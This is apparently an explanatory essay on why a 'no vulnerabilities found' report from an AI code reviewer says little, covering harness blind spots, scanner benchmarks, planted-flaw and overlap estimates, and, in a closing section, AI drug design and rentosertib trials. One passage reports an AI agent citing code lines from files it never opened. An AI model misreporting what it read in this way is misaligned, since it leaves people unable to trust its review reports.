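Few programs come with a formal proof of security, so someone who asks an AI "is this code secure?" usually gets a review. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes using an Anthropic model to search programs for unknown flaws. The prompt was a paragraph that essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability in the program. The model read the code and ran the program to test for suspected flaws. It then either reported a bug, with a working demonstration, or concluded that there was none.

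A bug report is easy to check. For example, the team found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. Someone can confirm the flaw by attacking a test machine and seeing whether it crashes. A tool called AddressSanitizer automates the check for errors in how a program uses memory. An earlier model produced 112 reports of such memory errors in the Firefox browser, all of them genuine.

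A report that lists no vulnerabilities gives the requester nothing to run to check its claim that no input does harm in any setting. One of a thousand runs found the OpenBSD flaw. Together, the runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which one it would be. Someone who had paid for a single run would probably have received a report that did not mention the flaw.

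When someone fixes a confirmed flaw, the claim that it is gone is also a claim of absence. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, cites a review by Naik in which 86 per cent of 3,067 AI-written patches blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw. Wheeler warns that a patch may stop one harmful input without fully repairing the flaw, so that similar inputs still get through. On the PatchBench benchmark, which also checks whether the underlying flaw is gone and the program still works, AI systems succeeded only about half the time.

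### What testing and reading can establish

The best-known statement of the problem comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1969) that people can use testing to show that bugs are present, "but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew which ones, so all of them had to be right. The problem is worse in security, because an attacker can look for the inputs that nobody tried.

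The remark has an exception. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by trying every one. Faster computers have made this more practical. A machine that tried a billion pairs of inputs a second would finish testing Dijkstra's multiplier in about seven months. But the same machine would need about 10^22 years to test the 64-bit multiplication that modern processors perform, and a program that reads files or network messages has far more possible inputs.

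Running every line of a program is much easier than trying every input, but it shows much less. FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line that automated tests had run five million times, according to Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues explain why the tests missed it. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. In that table, 65,535 means "no slice". Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so the numbers never get that high. The tests never included a frame with 65,536 slices. In such a frame, one slice is actually numbered 65,535, so the program treats a block that doesn't exist as part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

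In a shorter paper, *Structured programming*, Dijkstra concluded that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text, because there are too many inputs to sample. An AI reviewer that reads code also reasons from the text, but informally.

Rice's theorem, from 1951, shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program would ever delete its user's files. Take any program P, and write a new one that first simulates P, without letting it touch any real files, and then deletes the user's files. The new program deletes the files if and only if P halts, so the procedure could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

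Proofs about particular programs are still possible, as they are under the halting theorem. A checker can also avoid false reassurance by passing only the programs it can prove safe and flagging the rest, but it will then flag some safe programs.

*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners that look for malicious code in AI model files. One of them, ModelAudit, warned about all 70 groups of malicious files and 60 of the 65 harmless groups. The five groups it cleared were all harmless. Its warnings about harmless files were not arbitrary, because those files contained features that attackers can use to run code, but most people would not keep using a scanner that flags nearly everything.

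### What a clean report leaves out

A clean report may not show which code the reviewer read. In *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses*, Kawakoya, Shioji and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on old versions of 19 open-source projects with known flaws. The agents typically read 12 to 17 files, whatever the size of the project. That was about half of the files in the smallest projects, but only 0.2 per cent in those with more than 5,000 files. A report of "no vulnerabilities found" can therefore cover a much smaller share of a large project than of a small one.

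The reader also needs to know which attackers the reviewer considered. A web service may be safe against anonymous outsiders but let a logged-in user gain an administrator's powers. Whether something counts as a flaw can also depend on what the software is for. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, Peter Stöckli of GitHub gives the example of a library function that executes commands. The function is not a vulnerability if executing commands is the library's purpose, but an attacker can exploit it if this is an unintended side effect and data from strangers can reach it.

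Reviews also differ in the kinds of flaw they look for. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because these are easy to confirm, and had a final agent filter out bugs that were real but minor. Both choices suited their purpose. But a reader who saw only an empty list from such a search would not know that it was little evidence of, for example, whether the login page checked passwords.

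Finally, the report may not explain why the search stopped. Kawakoya and colleagues gave some agents a guide to where flaws tend to occur, a list of 13 patterns that tend to cause them, and a structured form for the results. The guidance helped on medium-sized projects, but on files of more than 5,000 lines the agents tended to stop early despite explicit instructions to continue, typically with about a third of their working memory unused. The researchers think the form was the main cause, because filling it in made the job seem complete.

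These agents reported nothing in the flawed function for any of the 21 known flaws in files that large. When the researchers gave agents the right files and only the list of patterns, the agents reported something in the flawed function in 15 cases, compared with 11 for agents without the list. The agents could evidently find many of these flaws when they looked in the right place. Each test ran only once per version of the code, so the exact numbers could easily change if the tests were repeated.

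### Different histories behind the same report

If a security review lists no flaws, the code may have none. The model may also have missed a flaw in code it read, never read the flawed code, or found the flaw but left it out of the report, whether by accident or deliberately. The requester sees the same empty list in every case.

*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examines how AI security reviews can miss vulnerabilities even when the model makes no mistake. A harness is the software that selects the code, passes it to the model, processes the replies and writes the report. Evron studied 12 open-source harnesses, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cisco and Visa, and identified 13 points where they can lose a real vulnerability.

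A review can miss a vulnerability because the model never sees the relevant code. To save money, a harness may use simple rules to choose which files the model reads, or try to identify the functions an outsider could reach and discard the rest. OpenAnt, which Evron helps to maintain, removes 96.4 per cent of functions this way. Most of them are probably irrelevant, but the model cannot examine any that the harness removes by mistake.

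Findings can also be lost after the model replies. Three of the harnesses require an exact format and treat anything else as "no vulnerability", so a badly formatted warning counts as a clean result. Another harness compares new findings with old records. If a fixed bug comes back, the harness matches it to the record marked "fixed" and leaves it out of the report. Two harnesses can reuse an old clean result after the code or the harness has changed.

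In one demonstration, Evron prepared a file with a serious flaw, and six harnesses dropped the file before their models saw the code. Only one harness disclosed the loss anywhere that a user would look. Evron considered a loss disclosed if the report or another documented output named the missing item or included a count that someone could trace to it. A message that appeared only in a log was not enough.

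Upgrading the model does not fix these problems, because they lie outside it. They matter more when the code comes from strangers, since someone who knows a harness's rules could exploit them.

The study shows that these losses can happen, but Evron did not measure how often they happen in real projects. Six of the 13 kinds occurred without notice in only one harness each. The demonstration tested the harnesses' file selection without running their models, and a model that could open files itself might have found the missing one. Maintainers had fixed many of the problems before the paper appeared.

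Lan and colleagues' results suggest how much harm can come from confusing "not analysed" with "clean". Another of their scanners, ModelScan, was right every time it reached a verdict, but it reached one for only 67 of the 135 groups of files that the researchers had labelled as malicious or harmless. It gave no warning about 113 groups. It had correctly cleared 45 of these and failed to finish analysing the other 68, of which 48 were malicious. Someone who assumed that no warning meant a clean result would have accepted all 113, 42 per cent of them malicious. The researchers noticed the problem because they kept the two outcomes separate.

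### How much a clean report should reassure

How far a clean report should lower someone's suspicion depends on how often the review reports nothing when a serious flaw exists. Let p be the probability of a serious flaw before the review, and m the probability that the review misses it. If the review never raises false alarms, then

P(flaw, given a clean report) = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p).

Suppose 80 of 100 programs have a serious flaw and the other 20 do not. If a security review finds nothing in half of the flawed programs, 40 flawed programs and 20 sound ones get clean reports, so a program with a clean report still has a 67 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If the review finds nothing in only a tenth of the flawed programs, 8 flawed programs and 20 sound ones get clean reports, and the chance falls to 29 per cent.

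A review with a low miss rate and one with a high miss rate could produce identical reports, and the requester seldom knows which rate applies. If the requester thinks the two rates equally likely, the average miss rate is 30 per cent and the probability of a flaw is about 55 per cent. But if the review reports a flaw and someone has seen a working demonstration of it, the probability of a flaw is close to 100 per cent, however many others the review missed.

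The miss rate also varies between reviewers. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. The versions differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the earlier model's failure to find flaws in a piece of Firefox code was weak evidence that the code had none. Testing a reviewer on programs with known flaws can give an estimate of its miss rate, although flaws in the requester's own program may be harder or easier to find.

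Repeated reviews cannot find flaws in code that every review skips. Suppose a harness drops half of the code, a serious flaw is equally likely to be in either half, and the model finds every flaw in the code it receives. The review misses half of the flaws, so a clean report still leaves a 67 per cent chance of one. Running the same harness again, even with a better model, does not change that figure. A different harness helps only if it skips different code, and in Evron's demonstration four of the six harnesses dropped the file for the same reason.

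### What a clean report should contain

Evron advises users to read a clean report as "no finding was produced". To make a clean report more informative, a harness should list everything it skipped and why, and record errors and timeouts as "not analysed". It should also keep uncertain code in the review at a lower priority instead of discarding it.

Some security review tools already produce evidence that would help someone check a review that finds nothing, but they leave it out of the report. *Antaeus* (2026) describes a system that looks for operations where a mistake could be dangerous. For each one, it records the conditions that would make the operation safe, whether the code meets them, and why. Its final report includes only the functions that fail at least one condition. If it also included the functions that pass, someone could check the reasoning for a few of them. GitHub's reviewers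 have their agents list a program's components, entry points and possible user actions before the search begins. Even a requester who cannot read code might notice if that list left out, for example, the payment page.

Records of what the reviewer read should come from the harness, not the model's own account. Kawakoya and colleagues checked 26 runs and found one in which the agent cited lines in files it had never opened. It had seen the lines in search results but had not read the surrounding code.

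A more informative clean report could include the following:

| Contents | What someone could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the code opened and skipped | Whether the review covered the whole program | Whether the model understood what it read |
| Attackers and entry points considered | Whether they match how people use the program | Attacks that nobody thought of |
| Kinds of flaw sought, and the rules that ran | Whether an important kind is missing | Flaws of other kinds |
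| Reason for stopping, with errors and timeouts | Whether the search finished | What a longer search would find |
| Reasons why each risky operation is safe | A sample of the reasons | Operations the tool did not recognise as risky |
| Formal proof of a named property | The proof, by machine | Every other property |

The first five make it easier to see how thorough the search was, but they do not show that the code is safe. Any coverage log would have included the line in FFmpeg, for example. Only the proof covers every input, and it applies only to the specific property being proved.

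Some programming languages offer a limited guarantee of this kind because their rules prevent most memory errors. But Carlini and colleagues report that their model found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor written in such a language. A virtual machine monitor keeps the customers of a cloud computing service separate when they share a computer. Software that controls hardware directly has to switch off the language's protection in places, and the error was in one of them. A clean report that relied on the language's guarantee would need to list those places so that a reviewer could examine them separately.

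## Estimating what a security review missed

A tester can estimate a reviewer's miss rate, which a clean report does not show, by giving the reviewer programs with known flaws or by planting flaws in the requester's own program. A tester can also compare several reviewers' lists of flaws and use the overlap to estimate how many flaws all of them missed.

### Programs with known flaws

Pellew and Raza (2026), in *RealVuln*, tested 15 scanners on 26 small, deliberately vulnerable Python web applications made for teaching or hacking competitions. They hand-labelled 676 flaws and 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code that look dangerous. A scanner got credit for a flaw if it named the right file, gave an acceptable type of flaw, and pointed to within ten lines of the right place. The table gives some of the results. Recall is the share of the flaws that a scanner found, and precision is the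 share of its reports that were correct.

| Scanner | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 80.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.1% | 77.4% |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 26.3% | 92.7% |
| Semgrep (rule-based) | 17.5% | 20.5% |
| Snyk Code (rule-based) | 16.7% | 28.2% |
| GitHub's SecLab agent, using GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 60.5% |

The best general-purpose model therefore missed half of the flaws. GitHub's agent did badly because it picks three to five kinds of threat for each program and ignores the rest. Some of the misses came from scans that never finished. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, returned results for only 19 of the 26 applications, and the scoring counts every flaw in the other seven as missed.

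Pellew and Raza disclose that they develop Kolega.Dev, the scanner at the top of the table, and they have published their labels, the scanners' output and the scoring code. Their main score gives recall nine times the weight of precision, which puts Kolega.Dev first. With equal weights, Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes first and Kolega.Dev sixth. Recall is the right measure for someone with a clean report, but a scanner can raise its recall by flagging more code. Kolega.Dev's figures imply that it flagged roughly 1,400 issues, about 860 of them wrongly.

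Recall on ordinary software could be lower than these figures. The applications are public, so the models may have seen them, and perhaps their flaws, in training. The applications also have about one flaw for every 30 lines of code, so a reviewer can find flaws with little searching. On the other hand, the models date from early 2026, and the stronger ones released since then may have higher recall.

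In June, Snyk, another scanner vendor, published its own benchmark, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026). It tested three Claude models, in five configurations, on ten small JavaScript applications. Average recall ranged from 68 to 81 per cent. However, the 44 flaws to be found were those Snyk's scanner had reported, so the scanner scored 100 per cent by construction. The researchers, who all work for Snyk, acknowledge this and call the benchmark a study of agreement, not of accuracy. On RealVuln, which uses a different programming language and hand-made labels, Snyk's scanner found 16.7 per cent of the flaws. Each vendor's scanner came first on the vendor's own benchmark, so a buyer learns more from a scanner's results on another company's benchmark.

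Newer models still miss many flaws. Semgrep, whose scanner is also in the table, tested several on insecure direct object references, which let a user see someone else's data by changing an identifier such as an invoice number. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports that Claude Opus 5 found 38.2 per cent of these flaws, GPT-5.6 Terra 29.4 per cent and Claude Mythos 13.9 per cent. The older Claude Opus 4.7 found 23.5 per cent, with the same precision as Mythos. Yet Mozilla had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox while testing a Mythos model, so a reviewer's recall on one kind of flaw is evidently a poor predictor of its recall on another.

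Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, measured only how often a reviewer misses flaws in code that it has read. They gave their tool, CREED, the functions that contained 50 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. CREED prompts a language model to identify what the programmer was assuming and when that assumption would fail. One sign-in function, for instance, gave the same error message for an unknown email address and a wrong password, so that strangers could not find out who had an account. But it did extra work when the account existed, so they could still find out from the slower response.

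CREED correctly explained 39 of the 50 vulnerabilities, a recall of 78 per cent, and produced about eight findings for each vulnerability it correctly explained. If a reviewer with the same recall read only half of the flawed functions in a program, it would find 39 per cent of the flaws. A vendor that quotes recall on selected functions leaves out the flaws missed because the reviewer never read the code containing them.

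### Running the same review again

Tal and colleagues ran each configuration five times on each application with the same prompt and code, for 250 runs in all. When a model found one of Snyk's reference flaws, it usually found it every time. Counting each configuration separately, the models found 158 distinct reference flaws, 134 of them in all five runs. The models' other reports were much less consistent. Of 161 distinct ones, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

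A report that recurs in every run can still be wrong. In one application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and never sent it to a database. In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk's scanner had missed, and Tal and colleagues think that one is probably real. Someone had to look at the code to tell the two apart.

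Models also tend to miss the same flaws on each run. Claude Opus 4.6, at its medium setting, found the same 25 reference flaws in all five runs. At its high setting, it missed every path traversal flaw (one that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder) in the largest application in all five runs. If a model missed a random 30 per cent of flaws on each run, it would miss only 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent, in all five, far less than in these results.

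Variation between runs can still help. PentesterLab (2026), a training site for security testers, discusses an experiment in which the company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. It argues that getting different answers to the same task can be useful in this field. The OpenBSD flaw, which one run in a thousand found, is an example. The argument is probably right, but repetition only helps with flaws that a model finds occasionally, not with those it never finds. A requester with a clean report doesn't know which kind of flaw remains.

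### Planted flaws

A benchmark measures a reviewer on other people's code. To measure the reviewer on their own code, a requester can copy the program, add flaws to the copy and ask for a review without mentioning them. The request stays as short as before, and all the extra work is in checking the reviewer.

Suppose the programmer plants 30 flaws and the reviewer finds them all. Its miss rate, m, may still not be zero. If it misses each flaw independently with probability m, then

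chance of finding all 30 = (1 − m)³⁰.

A reviewer that misses about 9.5 per cent of flaws has a 5 per cent chance of finding all 30 planted ones, and a higher miss rate makes that chance smaller. So if a reviewer finds all 30, its miss rate is below about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that after n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To bring the limit down to 1 per cent, the programmer would have to plant about 300 flaws and the reviewer would have to find them all. If the reviewer missed three of the original 30, its miss rate could be as high as 24 per cent.

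The calculation assumes that each planted flaw is a separate test. This assumption fails if 30 flaws are split evenly between two files, because a harness that skips one file misses half of them. Spreading the flaws at random through the program avoids this problem and also tests how much of the program the reviewer reads. If a harness dropped half the code, the chance that all 30 flaws were in the other half would be about one in a billion. Planted flaws would therefore expose most of the silent losses that Evron found in AI review harnesses, at least when those losses are large.

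Planted flaws are a much weaker test of whether a review catches subtle flaws. A programmer plants the flaws that come to mind, which are likely to be the ones a reviewer looks for. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw depended on a video frame with 65,536 slices, and few people would think to plant that. The 10 per cent limit therefore applies only to flaws like those planted. Restoring old flaws that have since been fixed makes the test more realistic, because someone made those mistakes in this program. But if the fix is public, the model may have learned about it in training.

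If a reviewer finds genuine flaws as well as planted ones, a tester can estimate how many genuine flaws remain. Suppose the reviewer finds 24 of 30 planted flaws, or 80 per cent, and 12 genuine ones. If genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, those 12 are about 80 per cent of the total, so there are about 15 and three remain. When the reviewer finds no genuine flaws, this method always gives an estimate of zero, even if the reviewer is bad. The requester must then use the share of planted flaws the reviewer missed to estimate how likely it is to have missed a genuine one.

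### Overlap between reviewers

Two reviewers working separately have probably found most of the flaws if their findings are mostly the same, and have probably missed many if their findings are mostly different. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

In November 2026 the security firm Echo published a comparison that can be used to estimate what a security review missed. Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, search the same three open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, describes the projects as two Maven libraries and one npm package, which are components used in Java and JavaScript software. The models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and issues that no attacker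 could reach, which left 121 distinct potential issues. According to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), which carries Echo's press release, 100 of these were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three. Echo sells a product that runs several models together, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a small overlap.

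Another security firm, SRLabs, found a similar pattern in *beyond fable*. Four models reviewed two code bases and together caught 53 categories of vulnerability, but only two of those categories were caught by all four.

The Chao2 formula estimates how many issues all the reviewers missed. With three reviewers it is

unseen ≈ (2/3) × (found by one)² ÷ (2 × found by two).

For Echo's results, this gives (2/3) × 100² ÷ (2 × 20), or about 167 missed issues. The models would then have found 121 of about 288 issues, or 42 per cent.

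To see where the formula comes from, suppose that there are N issues and that each model has the same chance, d, of finding each one. The expected numbers are

- found by no model: N(1 − d)³
- found by exactly one: 3Nd(1 − d)²
- found by exactly two: 3Nd²(1 − d)

The first number equals the square of the second divided by three times the third, so N and d do not have to be measured. Echo's figures imply that d is one sixth and that all three models should have found about 1.3 issues in common, and they found one. The simple model therefore fits the data well, but so would other explanations that give very different numbers of unseen issues.

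### How far to trust the estimate

The table shows how the estimate changes with some assumptions that Echo's published totals cannot settle.

| Assumption | Estimated unseen issues |
|---|---|
| Echo's figures as published | 167 |
| Five of the 20 shared issues were really pairs of different issues | 269 |
| Ten of the 100 single issues were really five shared ones | 108 |
| 29 of the 100 single issues were false alarms | 84 |
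| The overlap was mostly in one project | 344 |

The second and third rows concern matching, which means deciding whether two differently worded reports describe the same issue. A few such decisions can raise the estimate by about 60 per cent or cut it by about a third.

The fourth row matters because nobody has confirmed most of the 121 issues. The models rated 55 of them High or Critical, and Echo tried to exploit each of those. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that 31 kept a severe rating, 11 worked but did much less damage than the model had predicted, and 13 did not work at all. If the same share of all 121 issues were false, about 29 would be false alarms. False alarms inflate the estimate because a mistake made by only one model looks like a real issue that the other models missed. Agreement between models does not prove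 that an issue is real, since only one of the eight raw findings common to all three models survived Echo's filtering.

GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits for these tests, although Echo found it the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit. Its unreliability doesn't matter for the exploits that worked, but a failed exploit is weaker evidence because a better attacker might have succeeded. Some of the 13 could therefore be genuine.

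The last row shows the effect of pooling the three projects. If, for example, they had 40, 40 and 20 single issues and 16, 3 and 1 shared ones, their separate estimates would be about 33, 178 and 133, which add up to 344. The sum of the separate estimates is never less than the pooled estimate and can be far more. A company that uses only one of the libraries would in any case want the estimate for that library.

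Some flaws are also harder to find than others, so the formula tends to give a minimum. The easy flaws produce most of the overlap and make the search look more complete than it is. If the projects contained another 500 flaws that none of the models could recognise, Echo's figures would be the same. Models trained on similar data may well fail to recognise the same flaws.

Differences between the models, by contrast, make the estimate too high. Suppose each of three reviewers read a different third of a program and found every flaw there. Their lists would not overlap, and the formula would give an unlimited number of unseen flaws when there were none. Something similar happened in Echo's study with a flaw that let an attacker crash a service with 512 bytes of data. Only Mythos found it. Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie told Smith that GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6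 Sol read it but was looking for a different kind of attack.

Echo also ran each model only once per project, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs rather than a difference between models. Saggie says another model will very likely find bugs that the first one missed. That is plausible, but Echo would have had to compare the other model with a second run of the first to show that changing models is what helps. The extra reports in Snyk's benchmark show how much one model's reports can vary between runs. The Chao2 formula, applied to those five runs, predicts about 107 further reports, many of them presumably false.

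The figure of 167 is therefore a rough guide, and the true number could be well below a hundred or in the high hundreds. It is much safer to conclude that a typical model missed more than half of what the three found together. On average, each model found about 48 of the 121 issues, or 39 per cent. The conclusion would hold even if there were no unseen issues and 29 of the issues found by only one model were false alarms.

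### Asking for a fix

After a review finds something, the next request is often "fix this vulnerability", which is just as short and whose results are similarly hard to measure. In a 2026 study by 1Password, which makes a password manager, complex patches fully succeeded 26.0 per cent of the time. Trail of Bits argued that the study's prompts and settings had distorted the result.

Recall and success rates depend on the prompt and settings as well as the model, so neither the 26 per cent figure nor the success rate of about half on PatchBench applies to every way of asking. Pellew and Raza gave every general-purpose model the same prompt and deliberately did not tune it. An engineer choosing a patching tool would want to know what it can do when set up well, but a figure from a carefully tuned system could be too optimistic for a requester who types three words and accepts the default settings.

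The requester can at least rerun the original exploit, though that tests only one input. They can also give the patched code back to the reviewer that found the flaw, but a reviewer that reports the flaw in both versions cannot tell whether the patch worked. Liu and Böhme tested CREED for this weakness by giving it the flawed and repaired versions of each function. They counted a pair as correct only if CREED reported the flaw in the first and not in the second. If the reviewer reports nothing after the patch, the requester has another clean report, which may have missed what is left of the flaw.

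### What someone who cannot read code can do

Before choosing a reviewer, a requester can ask for its recall on the kinds of flaw that matter most to them. A shop, for example, would care more about customers seeing each other's orders than about memory errors. The best figure would come from a tester with nothing to sell, who used whole programs published after the model was trained.

The requester can also pay a programmer to plant flaws and keep the list of them secret until the review is finished. If each planted flaw comes with a test that triggers it, the requester can confirm that the flaw is real without understanding it. Comparing the list with the reviewer's findings then mostly means matching file names and line numbers. An AI system could plant the flaws more cheaply, but it might choose the same kinds that an AI reviewer looks for.

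A second review by a different model may cost very little. Mitchell reports that Echo spent about $303 on the Mythos runs, but about $30 on those with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 on those with GLM-5.3. If the second reviewer finds a serious flaw and supplies a working reproducer, the requester can see without any expertise that the first reviewer's clean report was wrong. But if every reviewer returns an empty list, the Chao2 formula divides zero by zero, so it cannot distinguish a sound program from one whose flaws none of the reviewers can find.

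The requester can still use planted flaws in that case. If the reviewer found all 30 and nothing else, its miss rate could be as high as 10 per cent. In the earlier example, where 80 of 100 programs had a serious flaw, that miss rate left a 29 per cent chance of a serious flaw after a clean report. If the reviewer found all of 300 planted flaws, the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. Both figures assume that a genuine flaw would be no harder to find than the planted ones. A requester who cannot read code has to trust whoever planted the flaws that this is true.

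## Molecules and materials: checking by experiment

A laboratory can test a molecule without trusting its designer, but someone has to make it first, because the written design leaves out most of what determines whether it works. Chemical notation gives the atoms and the bonds between them, but whether the molecule sticks to its target also depends on how both bend and move in water. To work as a medicine, it must then reach the right organ and stay there long enough, without disrupting the body's thousands of other proteins or breaking down into something poisonous. Even then, it will not help if the target has little to do with the disease, and nobody can learn that by studying the molecule.

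### From computer to patient

Drug developers test candidates in stages, starting with the cheapest tests. Most stages use surrogate tests, which are quick, cheap measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters.

| Stage | What people measure | What it stands in for | Typical time | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed binding | Predicted fit between molecule and target | Actual binding | Hours to days | About three-quarters of top-scoring molecules in one large test |
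| Laboratory assay | Binding, and effects on cells | Effects in a living body | 4.5 years, including redesign | 49% of projects |
| Animal study | Harm, and how much of the drug reaches the blood | Safety and dose in people | 1 year | 31% |
| Phase 1 trial | Side effects in dozens of people, often healthy ones | Safety in patients | 2.3 years | 48% |
| Phase 2 trial | Early signs of benefit in dozens or hundreds of patients | Benefit in a larger, longer trial | 3.6 years | 71% |
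| Phase 3 trial | Benefit and harm in hundreds or thousands of patients | Benefit and harm in everyone who will take the drug | 3.3 years | 42% |

The figures for human trials come from a 2021 report by the trade group BIO and two partners, covering the previous decade. The figures for assays and animal studies are estimates that Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly published in 2010. In both sets, a candidate counts as failed if the company dropped it, even for financial reasons.

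After Phase 3, regulators take another 1.3 years on average and turn down about 9 per cent of applications. The chance that a candidate entering Phase 1 eventually wins approval is therefore

0.52 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079,

or about 8 per cent, after an average of ten and a half years.

Phase 2 has the highest failure rate, probably because it is usually the first good test of whether acting on the target helps patients. AI may not have lowered that rate much. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues looked at AI-discovered molecules that had completed trials. Between 80 and 90 per cent had succeeded in Phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only about 40 per cent had succeeded in Phase 2. Only about ten molecules had completed Phase 2, so that figure is very uncertain. Still, it would make sense if AI were better at designing molecules with drug-like properties than at identifying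 which proteins cause a disease.

### High scores and bad outcomes

A design can do well on a surrogate test because the test overrates it, and this risk grows with the number of designs tested. Suppose no molecule has a true binding score above 10, but the scoring program mistakenly adds 5 points to one molecule in a million. A search of 100,000 molecules will probably include no such mistake. A search of a billion will include about a thousand, and any of those with a true score above 5 will outrank every correctly scored molecule.

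Jiankun Lyu, John Irwin and Brian Shoichet found in 2023 that as collections of molecules grow, the best scores improve, but more molecules also reach the top of the list through errors in the scoring. An AI system that adjusts its designs to raise the score is searching a very large collection, so it can run into the same problem. Making and testing the molecules exposes these errors fairly cheaply.

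A surrogate test can also be accurate and still mislead. After a heart attack, people with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so the drugs had already passed the surrogate test in these patients. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, more than twice the death rate on placebo, where 26 of 743 died.

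A recent example comes from idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that gradually fills the lungs with scar tissue. The review *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes promising Phase 2 results for the drug bexotegrast. After 12 weeks of treatment, a scan signal for collagen, the main material in scars, had fallen by 20 per cent, and patients on the drug had lost less lung capacity. But in 2025 its developer, Pliant, stopped the larger trial that followed, after a safety board found more IPF-related adverse events in the treated patients than in the placebo group.

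### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine designed with AI, is also a drug for IPF. According to *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, the approved drugs slow the disease but do not reverse it. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) note in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that other proposed targets had failed to produce effective treatments.

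Insilico used one AI system, PandaOmics, to choose a new drug target and another, Chemistry42, to generate and refine molecules to block it, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*. The target is TNIK, an enzyme that relays signals that make cells produce scar tissue. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that part of the resulting molecule, rentosertib, forms a hydrogen bond with one particular amino acid in the enzyme, and a water-repelling part fills a deep pocket. This is a good explanation of how rentosertib could block TNIK, but it doesn't show whether blocking TNIK helps patients.

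*AI Meets IPF*, the developers' own account, reports that the project took 30 months to reach its first clinical tests. It also acknowledges that speed matters little unless the drugs pass all three phases of trials, which no AI-discovered drug had done when the account appeared in 2025.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients in China. For 12 weeks, 18 patients took 30 milligrams of the drug once a day, 18 took 30 milligrams twice a day, 18 took 60 milligrams once a day and 17 took a placebo. The trial mainly tested safety. In the three treated groups, 72 to 83 per cent of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 per cent on placebo. The side effects that most often led patients to stop treatment were liver toxicity and diarrhoea.

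The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. In the group taking 60 milligrams once a day, it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (95 per cent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). In the placebo group it fell by 20.3 millilitres (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 millilitres, with a 95 per cent interval of about −11 to 248 by a rough calculation from the two published intervals. The result is therefore compatible with a large benefit or with none. Because the trial tested three doses, the best result may also be partly due to luck.

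*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* classes rentosertib as a success for computed structure prediction followed by laboratory chemistry. That seems fair, since the software produced a molecule good enough to try in people. But 12 weeks of lung capacity measurements in 35 people cannot show whether the drug works, and bexotegrast also looked good at 12 weeks.

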